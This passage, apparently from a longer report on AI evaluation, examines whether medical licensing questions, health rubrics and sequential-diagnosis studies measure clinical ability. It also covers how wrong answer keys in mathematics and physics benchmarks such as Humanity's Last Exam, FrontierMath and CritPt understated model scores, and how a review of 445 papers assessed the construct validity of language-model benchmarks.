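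In 2024 clinicians working with Google re-examined the test questions and judged 7.4 per cent of them, about 94, unfit for use because they lacked key information, were marked with the wrong answer or had several correct answers. A model that scores 96 per cent disagrees with the answer key on only about 51 questions, so it must match the key on at least 43 of those 94. Guessing would match about 24. The model may have inferred which answer the question writer intended, as a well-drilled student does. The questions may also have been in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination, which is hard to rule out for questions taken from the web.

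### What the questions leave out

One MedQA question concerns a man of 27 who has had pain on urinating for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend, but the question also states that he recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Cancún, and it gives the results of a urinalysis, a microscope examination and a culture. The candidate only has to pick chlamydia from the four options. In a clinic, a doctor would have to ask about travel and sex in a way that got an honest reply, choose the tests, and decide when there had been enough of them. The doctor would then have to explain the result, and persuade the patient that his girlfriend needed testing too. (Clinical skills stations were an attempt to examine some of this in people.)

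A total score also doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. Sun and colleagues note that GPT-4 reached a passing score on Japan's medical licensing examination, but that language models sometimes chose options on it that a doctor must avoid.

### Taking away the right answer

In 2025 Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford altered MedQA questions to test how far models relied on familiar patterns. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice, and kept the 68 questions that a clinician confirmed still made sense. Reasoning from the facts of the case should still rule out the other three options, but a model that has only learned to associate certain symptoms with a certain answer may pick the nearest substitute when that answer is missing.

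All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 answered 6 fewer of the 68 questions correctly, a drop of 9 percentage points. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 11 fewer correctly (16 points) and Llama 3.3 70B answered 26 fewer (38 points), with the other three models in between. The two models with the smallest drops were the only ones trained to reason at length before answering. Leading models now generally work this way, so their scores would probably drop less than those of GPT-4o or Llama did.

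The new format is harder in itself, so recall may not explain the whole loss. Most medical questions ask for the most likely diagnosis, which a candidate can find by comparing the options. To choose "none", the candidate has to judge every option too unlikely, without knowing how unlikely is enough. People also find such questions harder. Bedi and colleagues did not give the altered questions to doctors, so nobody knows how many of the 26 lost answers a good doctor would also have missed.

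To remove medical knowledge from the test, Maxime Griot and colleagues invented an organ, the Glianorex, and had language models write textbooks and multiple-choice questions about it. Physicians scored 27 per cent, close to chance. Models that had never seen the textbooks averaged 64 per cent, so they must have been picking up cues in the wording. The models may have found these cues unusually easy to spot because language models wrote the questions, whereas professional examiners work hard to remove such cues. The experiment shows that models can score well without knowing the subject, but it doesn't measure how much of a MedQA score comes from spotting cues.

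### The dispute over construct validity

Ahmed Alaa and colleagues argued in 2025 that designers of medical benchmarks should have to show construct validity, as designers of psychological tests do. Papers had gone from reporting accuracy on licensing questions to claiming that a model "encodes clinical knowledge" or reasons like a physician, and Alaa and colleagues wanted evidence that such accuracy supported those claims. They compared popular benchmarks with real clinical data and found significant gaps.

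In an invented example of such a check, four models score 85, 88, 91 and 94 per cent on licensing questions, and 70, 72, 69 and 71 per cent on diagnosing patients from a hospital's records. The correlation between the two sets of scores is zero. All four models may be useful, but the licensing scores would not help the hospital choose between them.

In the same year, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer made a related argument against using the licensing examination as the default test of medical AI. It was designed for people with clinical training, they wrote, and evaluators should start from the tasks that hospitals would actually give a model. Few evaluators did so, and an earlier review by Bedi and colleagues had found that only 5 per cent of 519 studies of language models in health care used data from real patient care.

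Medical knowledge is necessary even if it isn't sufficient, so licensing questions could screen out weak models with little effort when models scored 40 per cent. They are of little use for this now that every serious candidate passes. Hospital records have drawbacks too, because the recorded diagnosis may be wrong and privacy rules prevent most outsiders from checking the results.

Sun and colleagues agree with the critics but want to keep benchmarks and interpret them better. They cite an analysis of 27 tasks in which three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) accounted for 82 per cent of the variation between language models. If a few general abilities explain most differences, a score on one set of tasks may predict performance on others better than the critics expect. However, newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, which would produce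 such factors even if licensing questions had no special connection with medicine.

### Rubrics instead of answer keys

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how models respond to people in 5,000 conversations about health. A group of 262 physicians, who between them had practised in 60 countries, wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a reply's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

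Suppose someone asks what their father should take for chest pain and sweating. The rubric might give 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 4 for asking about allergies and 3 for plain language, and deduct 6 for recommending a drug without a warning. A reply that urges an ambulance in plain language but also recommends a drug without a warning gets 10 + 3 − 6 = 7 points out of a possible 17, or 41 per cent.

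GPT-4.1, a language model, marks the replies. To check its marking, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed on, then compared their judgments with the model's. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians better than the average physician did in five of the seven conversation themes. This is good evidence that the model marks those criteria about as consistently as physicians do, but weaker evidence about the other criteria, most of which a single physician wrote for a single conversation.

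The physicians' own scores are harder to interpret. Doctors who wrote replies without AI help averaged 13 per cent, while OpenAI's o3 scored 60. When given model replies to start from, doctors could improve on those by OpenAI's models of September 2024, but not on those by its models of April 2025. The 13 per cent probably understates the quality of doctors' advice, because they don't normally write long replies to strangers, and a reply that covers more ground has more chances to earn points. In Messick's terms, thoroughness of writing may be construct-irrelevant variance, at least for a doctor who would have covered the remaining points in conversation. Models have continued to improve on the 1,000 hardest conversations, where o3 scored 32 per cent in May 2025 and GPT-5 scored 46 that August.

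### Diagnosis one question at a time

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tests several skills that MedQA leaves out. It converts 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated encounters. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

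A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and releases only what the doctor or AI system asks for. At first it replied "not available" when someone ordered a test that the published case didn't mention. This showed that the test was unlikely to help with the diagnosis, so the researchers had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that revealed the diagnosis.

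A second model, the judge, scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct because treatment would stay largely the same. Microsoft's physicians marked 112 diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the judge on five, four of which they thought it had marked too strictly. The check matters because the judge was OpenAI's o3, which also produced the AI system's best results and might have favoured its own wording.

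Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, another picks tests to distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the top-ranked disease. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the others for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 pursued a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser first, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

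Models working alone seem to be poor at deciding when to stop. A 2026 study summarised by the market research company M3 Global Research found that they tended to settle on a diagnosis too early, while several were still possible.

For comparison, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 American and British physicians with a median of 12 years' experience, 17 in primary care and four working as hospital generalists. The physicians spent about 12 minutes on each case and got 19.9 per cent right. The best of them got 41 per cent. MAI-DxO got 85.5 per cent in its most accurate version, and about 80 per cent in a version that spent less on tests than the physicians had. Contamination is unlikely to explain MAI-DxO's results, because it did about as well on the 56 most recent cases, most of them published after the models' training data ended.

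The physicians could not consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues, because they might have found the answers to the published cases online. The AI system had no search engine either, but it had been trained on far more text than any doctor can remember. A second version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, let some physicians use references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results, including those for a new set of more typical emergency cases. The new cases came from hospital records, according to the benchmark's website, Nori, Daswani and colleagues' *SDBench*.

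| Cases and conditions | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, no references (2025) | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 |
| Journal cases, no references (2026) | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
| Journal cases, with references (2026) | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| Emergency cases (2026) | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

The system's score hardly changes from row to row, but its advantage over physicians falls by more than half. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced an accuracy rate "more than four times higher" than that of experienced physicians. A year later, Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported a fairer comparison, in which the tool still had a large lead and was more than twice as accurate as general physicians.

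The underlying model accounts for about nine-tenths of the system's lead over physicians with references, and the panel of five adds the rest. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, reports that plain GPT-5 got 78.9 per cent of the journal cases right and that the panel raised this to 83.2. The panel mainly reduced cost, from an estimated $8,409 a case to $5,430. Physicians with references spent $4,725. A version of the panel with a budget spent $2,241 and got 80.9 per cent right.

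### Why the choice of doctors matters

The journal cases are records from Massachusetts General Hospital, chosen because they are difficult and instructive. A family doctor would usually refer such a patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues give the example of a complex cancer, where the generalist forms a first suspicion and sends the patient to an oncologist, who orders the advanced tests. Scoring generalists on the final diagnosis therefore tests them on work the health system doesn't ask them to do.

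The size of the effect depends on how good specialists are, which neither version of the study measured. Suppose the cases fall evenly into ten specialties, and a specialist solves 70 per cent of cases in their own field and 20 per cent of the rest. If the researchers hand out cases at random, the specialists will average 25 per cent, barely more than the generalists scored in 2025. If each case goes to the right specialist, they will average 70 per cent. A fair comparison would therefore need both specialists and a way to refer each patient to the right one.

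Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with hospital-like teams. They defend the comparison with generalists by arguing that no single doctor could master such a range of cases, and that the result still matters for clinicians in remote or poorly equipped places. These reasons support the claim that the system would outperform a generalist with nobody to consult. But Microsoft's ambition, as 字母榜 describes it, is a system better than the strongest clinical teams, and the study has not tested MAI-DxO against any team.

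The emergency cases partly answer the objection because they are closer to ordinary work. Still, a score of 47 per cent on them does not measure the accuracy of emergency departments. 字母榜 reports that the doctors worked alone and came mainly from general practice and general internal medicine. They typed questions to a language model and never saw a patient.

The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether the system behind the 2025 result could diagnose rare diseases ("zebras", in medical slang) but not recognise common ones ("horses"). None of the journal patients was healthy, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, so the researchers couldn't measure false alarms. If five of 1,000 people with headaches had a rare disease, a system that detected four of the five but also diagnosed the disease in 5 per cent of the others would raise about 54 alarms,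 50 of them false. On a benchmark made up only of the five, it would score 80 per cent.

### Trials with patients and clinicians

AI had a smaller lead over physicians when diagnosing real emergency patients from their records. In a separate study published in *Science*, an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 per cent of cases, against 55 per cent for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Hospital staff had already collected the information the model read, so the study did not test whether the model could have collected it itself. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) recommends using such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive.

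Access to a good model does not necessarily improve a person's decisions. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for a set of written cases. Those physicians scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with conventional resources scored 74, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Many of the physicians with access evidently did not adopt its better answers.

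The loss was larger among the public. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would. The study tested older models, including GPT-4o, and newer ones may be better at asking for details that users leave out. Licensing questions could not have revealed the problem, because their writers supply all the relevant information.

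Results from clinics have been more encouraging. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported in 2025 on 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had an AI tool checking their work. Of the patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8 per cent later said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so a study needs a great many patients to detect an effect.

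In a smaller study of Google's medical system AMIE, which 字母榜 also describes, 98 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston discussed their symptoms with the AI by text before an appointment. A physician supervised each conversation live, and the treating doctor could read it before seeing the patient. The study tested whether this arrangement was feasible, and 98 patients are too few to show whether it prevents rare but serious mistakes.

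Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at the same hospital. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. This will show whether the system can gather information from people, who, unlike the gatekeeper, may be frightened, vague or mistaken. To find out whether patients fare better, researchers would also have to let the system's advice influence the care of some patients, chosen at random, and track every patient's outcome.

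## Wrong answer keys in mathematics and physics benchmarks

The clinicians who re-examined MedQA judged about 7 per cent of its test questions unfit for use. Auditors have found more faults in mathematics and physics benchmarks, even though a calculation is either right or wrong. In some well-known benchmarks, over 40 per cent of the questions needed correction or removal.

*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) audits Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. One problem with a wrong key asks for every pair of positive whole numbers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85, which is 5 × 17. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the complete answer, every pair with m² + n² = 5(mn − 1). Of the two language models that marked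 it, one accepted the answer, but the other followed its instructions to treat the key as correct and gave GPT-5 no credit.

If a share e of a benchmark's answer keys is wrong, someone who knows everything scores only about 1 − e, and someone who solves a share p of the questions with correct keys scores about (1 − e) × p. For example, if a fifth of the keys are wrong, examinees who solve 95 and 70 per cent of the correctly keyed questions score 76 and 56 per cent. They stay in the right order, but both scores are too low and the gap shrinks from 25 points to 20.

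Wrong keys also account for a larger share of apparent mistakes as examinees improve. If e is the fraction of keys that are wrong and p is the fraction of correctly keyed questions an examinee solves, that share is e/(e + (1 − e)(1 − p)). With 5 per cent of keys wrong, it is about 10 per cent for an examinee who solves half of the correctly keyed questions, and 51 per cent for one who solves 95 per cent of them.

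### Keeping the questions that models fail

The same formula applies when designers make a benchmark harder by keeping only the questions that models get wrong. If 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and models solve 80 per cent of the other 950, the designers discard 760 sound questions and keep 190. Nearly all of the 50 questions with wrong keys survive, because a model that finds the right answer disagrees with the key. The share of questions with wrong keys therefore rises from 5 per cent to about 21 per cent (50 of 240). If models solved 95 per cent of the sound questions, about half of the remaining questions would have wrong keys.

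The designers of Humanity's Last Exam filtered their questions in this way. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, which nearly 1,000 contributors wrote for the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. A question went forward only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than guessing. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. If just 3 per cent of the attempts had wrong keys and all of those got through, they would make up 16 per cent of the questions that reached human reviewers. (This is rough, because contributors could revise a question and try again.)

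The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author. A wrong answer key stumps a model more easily than a correct one, so questions with honest mistakes had an advantage. The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, and each question got one to three reviews before a final round of approval. But The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on a question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

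### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30 per cent of the answers and supported about 50 per cent, while the other 20 per cent depended on interpretation. A contradiction doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, since papers can be wrong too. Scale AI later ran its own check and arrived at 18 per cent.

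Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), working for the Chinese company Alibaba, reviewed all of Humanity's Last Exam in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. One repaired question concerned a technique in which a small draft model proposes text and a larger target model accepts or rejects it. The question asked how often the target accepts the draft's proposals if the two are the same model. The key's answer was "less than always", on the grounds that the draft and target steps use different computing routines that give slightly different numbers. In theory, however, the target accepts every proposal.

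The number of repairs exaggerates the effect on scores, because many repairs changed only the worked solution, which is not used in marking. The scores give a better estimate of the share of questions whose wording or answer changed. On the changed text questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14 to 52 per cent, a gain of 38 points. On all the text questions it rose from 33 to 43 per cent, a gain of 10 points. If the gain came only from the changed questions, they must make up about 10/38 of the set, or 26 per cent. The same calculation for the other six models gives between 24 and 29 per cent, which is close to what filtering would produce from a pool in which slightly over 5 per cent of the keys were wrong.

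The seven models ranked in the same order after the repairs. Alibaba's own model gained 8 points, no more than its rivals, so the repairs don't seem to have favoured it. The repairs may have favoured models in general, since the reviewers used several models' attempts as evidence of the right answer.

Wrong keys also made models look overconfident. Phan and colleagues had models state their confidence in each answer, and took high confidence in wrong answers as a sign that this confidence did not reflect the limits of the models' ability. That was largely fair for the models of early 2025, most of which scored below 10 per cent. But on the questions that Zhai and colleagues changed, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) fell from 63 to 28 after the correction. In many of those cases, the model had stated high confidence in a correct answer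 that was marked wrong.

Testing organisations often catch a wrong key when their best candidates all choose the same "wrong" option. Wrong keys are harder to spot in a benchmark made of questions that strong models fail, because everyone expects failure. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested 29 models on 513 HLE questions, and every model missed the same 85. Some of those must be very hard and some probably have wrong keys, but right-or-wrong scores alone can't show which are which.

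### FrontierMath's second version

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath from original problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Each has an answer that a computer can check, often a whole number. The original set had 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1–3 and the 50 hardest in Tier 4.

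Early estimates that 7 to 10 per cent of problems were faulty rested on small samples and depended on what counted as a fault. According to the website systems-analysis.ru, an early second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six problems with missing assumptions. Two in 35 is 6 per cent, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 19 per cent. If missing assumptions also count as faults, the rate is 23 per cent and could be as high as 39 per cent.

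Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* on 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were correct. Human reviewers then checked the set, and version 2 came out on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42 per cent. The new version has 338 problems. The AI review therefore did not overstate the number of faulty problems, although the final count may include milder errors than the "fatal" ones it flagged.

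All scores rose after the corrections and the rankings stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 88 per cent on the corrected Tier 4, about 10 points higher than before.

Many of the faults seem to have done little harm. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, or 38 per cent. If the faults had made all 19 impossible to get right, no model could have scored above 62 per cent on the old version. Claude Fable 5 scored about 78 per cent, so it must have matched the old key on at least two-fifths of the faulty problems. In some of those, the missing assumption was probably one that any mathematician would have made, so the old answer was right.

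OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only ahead of announcing its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement. Epoch's agreement had allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying, and Epoch accepts that it should have been more open.

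A developer that has the problems could train on them, deliberately or by accident. If it also has the solutions, it can find out which of its model's answers were marked wrong because of errors in the key, whereas its rivals see only a low score. OpenAI's access doesn't seem to have given it a lasting lead, since a competitor's model scored highest on the corrected Tier 4.

### The physics audit

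Leading models' low scores on some physics benchmarks had puzzled people who used them. The models were failing half or more of the questions, yet physicists reported that AI was a great help with difficult calculations. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reports an audit of six benchmarks, led from Yale University. Three of the benchmarks draw on existing exercises and examinations, and three consist of new questions written by experts. The second group includes CritPt, which over 50 physicists modelled on small research projects.

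For four of the benchmarks, the team ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions and had physics PhD students review the 250 answers marked wrong. The reviewers blamed the model only if the question was well posed, the key was right and the model's answer was wrong. They recorded a grader error if automatic marking had rejected a right answer, and a benchmark error if the question or its key was at fault. They found 143 benchmark errors, 95 grader errors and 12 mistakes by the model.

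Many of the grader errors were trivial. One question asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P, with a fourth ball on top. The model answered P/(3√6), and the key has √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key's answer, but the benchmark's program compares how expressions are written, so it gave the model zero.

One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ to 1 − cos φ, where θ and φ are angles between stars. The answer key was −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the ratio cannot be negative, and a reviewer could have rejected the key without knowing any astronomy. The contributor had the right formula but made an arithmetic error in the last line, and the correct answer is 2 − √2.

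These are GPT-5.6 Sol's average scores before and after the audit:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter) | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
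| UGPhysics (undergraduate) | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |

The faults had also made differences between models look smaller. On CritPt, GPT-5.6 Sol led Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 15 points before the audit and by 33 after it.

Marking errors can change how models rank. Ballon and colleagues had two automatic judges mark the same mathematics answers from five models, and Gemini 3 Pro came first only with the stronger judge. Mathematicians examined 100 answers by GPT-5 on which the judges disagreed, and traced 14 of the disagreements to faults in the questions or keys. In the rest, the older, weaker judge was wrong 96.4 per cent of the time, mostly because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. The judges disagreed most on the hardest problems, which matter most for telling strong models apart.

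### Could the audit have inflated the scores?

The audit's method could have inflated scores. On four of the six benchmarks, the reviewers looked only at questions the model had failed, so they could not catch cases where it got credit for matching a wrong key. They also dropped faulty questions instead of repairing them, which removed failures from the results.

The audit dropped 86 of the 202 questions in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.7 per cent on the remaining 116, or about 91 right answers. If it failed repaired versions of all 86 dropped questions, its score on the full 202 would be 45 per cent, slightly lower than before the audit. If it solved half of them, the score would be 66 per cent. Ansari and colleagues reply that the dropped questions are not simply ones the model can't do, because in many cases its answer was right and the key was wrong.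 That is plausible, but the corrected score alone doesn't prove it.

The other two benchmarks provide a better test because specialists reviewed every question they took on, including those the model had got right, and repaired the faulty ones where they could. On CMT-Benchmark, they found faults in 30 of the 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. The model's score then rose from 61 to 87 per cent. The team used the same automatic marker both times, so the rise came from better questions and keys. Counting the dropped question as a failure would lower the new score only to 85.5 per cent.

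CMT-Benchmark also shows that reviewing only the questions a model was marked wrong on misses some faulty ones. Just 20 of its original questions were sound, so full marks on those would have given the model 40 per cent. The model scored 61 per cent and must therefore have got credit on faulty questions too. For the same reason, Humanity's Last Exam probably has more than 86 faulty physics questions.

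The specialists reviewed only 56 of CritPt's 70 challenges because the team couldn't find enough experts for the rest. They repaired 19 and dropped two. Even if the model had failed those two and all 14 unreviewed challenges, its score would be about 67 per cent, more than double the published 32.3. The questions' wording explains little of the difference, since the model scored 82.6 per cent on the 56 challenges before any repairs. Most of the difference must come from the answer keys, the marking or the test conditions. Outsiders can't tell which, because CritPt's official answers are secret and the specialists had to derive their own.

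That is also the weakest point of the CritPt result. One specialist worked on each challenge and could use AI tools, so the specialist and the model may sometimes have made the same mistake. A separate audit by Anthropic, in which experts corrected 31 of the problem statements, gave Claude Fable 5.1 a similar score of 88.4 per cent. Anthropic has an interest in a high score, but it used a different model and its own set of corrections.

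Pairs of PhD students reviewed 196 questions from the other four benchmarks and gave the same label to 71 per cent. Most of the disagreements were over whether the question or the grader was at fault, so they don't affect the count of the model's mistakes. In 22 cases, only one reviewer blamed the model. Even if the model was wrong in all 22, it made 34 mistakes in 250 apparent failures, or 14 per cent. However, the students had all read an AI-written preliminary review, which may have swayed both members of a pair in the same direction.

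The objection therefore weakens the figure for Humanity's Last Exam more than it weakens the general finding. The best models solve most well-posed physics problems with a definite answer, and the old scores greatly understated their ability.

The models still make mistakes that a careful physicist would avoid. One question asked for the sum of three numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly worked them out as 48, 16 and 128, but in all four attempts it added their reciprocals instead. On another question, it applied a rule about the centre of mass to the places where fragments of a projectile land, although the fragments can land at different times.

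Models do far worse on whole research projects. Ansari and colleagues tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) has 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. An agent has to review the literature, plan and do the work, and write it up. No system passed more than 46 of its 168 runs, or 27 per cent. Manual review attributed the failures mainly to loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition. That may well be right, but CritPt also consisted of new problems by working physicists, and its scores looked just as low until someone checked the answers. An independent audit of *FrontierPhysics* would show how many of the failures are due to errors in the benchmark.

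### Fifty unpublished problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day and physicists from neighbouring fields considerably longer. Some came from contributors' private notes, but more often contributors changed a calculation from one of their recent papers so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old. One problem is to redo a published calculation about a five-dimensional spacetime in four dimensions. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day to do this, and two of the weaker models reused the five-dimensional formulas.

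OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with internet access, at an average cost of under $3 each, and 46 without it. Because the test was a single run of 50 problems, a score of 49 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 90 to over 99 per cent. The answers were not public when the models were tested, but some contributors had used AI tools to work them out, so a few may have leaked. The one problem Astra missed with internet access was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the solution depends partly on a play on words in the question.

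On the first marking, Astra had solved nearly 90 per cent of the problems. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that when the researchers then showed the model the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, its reply attributed the mistakes to the human solutions. The contributors checked, agreed and corrected their answers. One of them, Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, now uses Astra to check his old papers for errors, one a day, and it flags possible errors in nearly all of them.

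So about five of the 50 keys were wrong, even though specialists had written them knowing that others would rely on them. Chandra and colleagues had not removed problems that models could solve, so 10 per cent is a fair guess at how often experts err on work this difficult before any filtering. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers had no reason to re-examine a key that Astra agreed with. If they had kept only the problems that Astra failed, about six would have remained, and all but one of those would have had a wrong key.

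Suvrat Raju, who coordinated the project, told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version. "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do," he said. Chandra and colleagues don't conclude that Astra can do everything a physicist does. Before reaching a concrete calculation, a physicist has to choose a question worth asking and find a version of it that can be solved, and in their experience current agents are poor at both.

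### Who can mark the examinee?

If an examinee knows more than the people who wrote the answer key, a disagreement between them no longer shows who is wrong. The examiners can still check the examinee's argument, because following an argument is usually easier than finding it. Karch had overlooked his own error but could recognise it once the model pointed it out. Similarly, anyone can confirm that (9, 2) is a solution to the olympiad problem, even though few people could find every solution.

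This works less well when the argument is long or the examiner is in a hurry, because a fluent model might persuade an expert to give up a correct answer. The contributors to *TheoPhysEval* knew which solution was theirs and which was the model's, and only the model's apparent failures led to a dispute. A stricter procedure would show another specialist both solutions without saying where they came from, and would include some problems on which the model and the key agreed.

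Mathematicians can avoid relying on anyone's authority by writing a statement and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A computer then checks that every step follows from the ones before, which requires no answer key or understanding of the subject. Epoch AI has used this method for FrontierMath Erdős, a newer set of 68 problems, because checking the proofs by hand would take far too much work.

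Errors can remain in the statement of the problem. Of the 68 statements, 50 came from an existing Google collection and AI translated the other 18 into Lean. Epoch warns that some may contain mistakes because its staff are not Lean experts. Such mistakes are easy to make. In Lean's counting numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 is 0 because there are no negative numbers. A statement involving subtraction can therefore mean something its author never intended, and a model could prove it without solving the original problem. But a statement is often only a few lines long, so far more people can check it than can check a proof of hundreds of pages.

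Machine checking also gives the examinee a way to challenge a faulty question. If a slip has made the statement false, nobody can prove it. But a model that notices the slip can often prove that the statement is false, and the same program can check that proof, so no expert has to decide whether to believe the model. Physicists can use this for the mathematical part of a problem, but Lean cannot check whether the equations describe the real fluid, star or material. It also cannot check a diagnosis or a piece of legal advice.

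## Whether language-model benchmarks measure what they name

A benchmark can have a perfect answer key and still fail to measure the ability it is named for. In November 2025, Bean and colleagues published a review of how well designers guard against this, covering 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks.

The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, screened the titles and abstracts and kept 522, from which 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445. In a check on 50 papers, the model had wrongly rejected one of the 40 it discarded, so the full screening probably lost about 40 relevant papers. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference.

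One reviewer read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about it. These are the main results:

| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Used a contested definition (share of the definitions offered) | 47.8% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
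| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

A definition counted as contested if the field has several competing ones or no clear one, as with "harmlessness".

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers and agreed on 68.1 per cent of answers on average. Bean and colleagues correct this for chance with the formula κ = (P − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), where P is the share of agreement and k is the number of possible answers. κ is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement, and it averaged 0.524. Reviewers agreed 80 per cent of the time on whether a paper included a human baseline (κ = 0.61), but 49 per cent of the time on whether a definition was contested (κ = 0.32).

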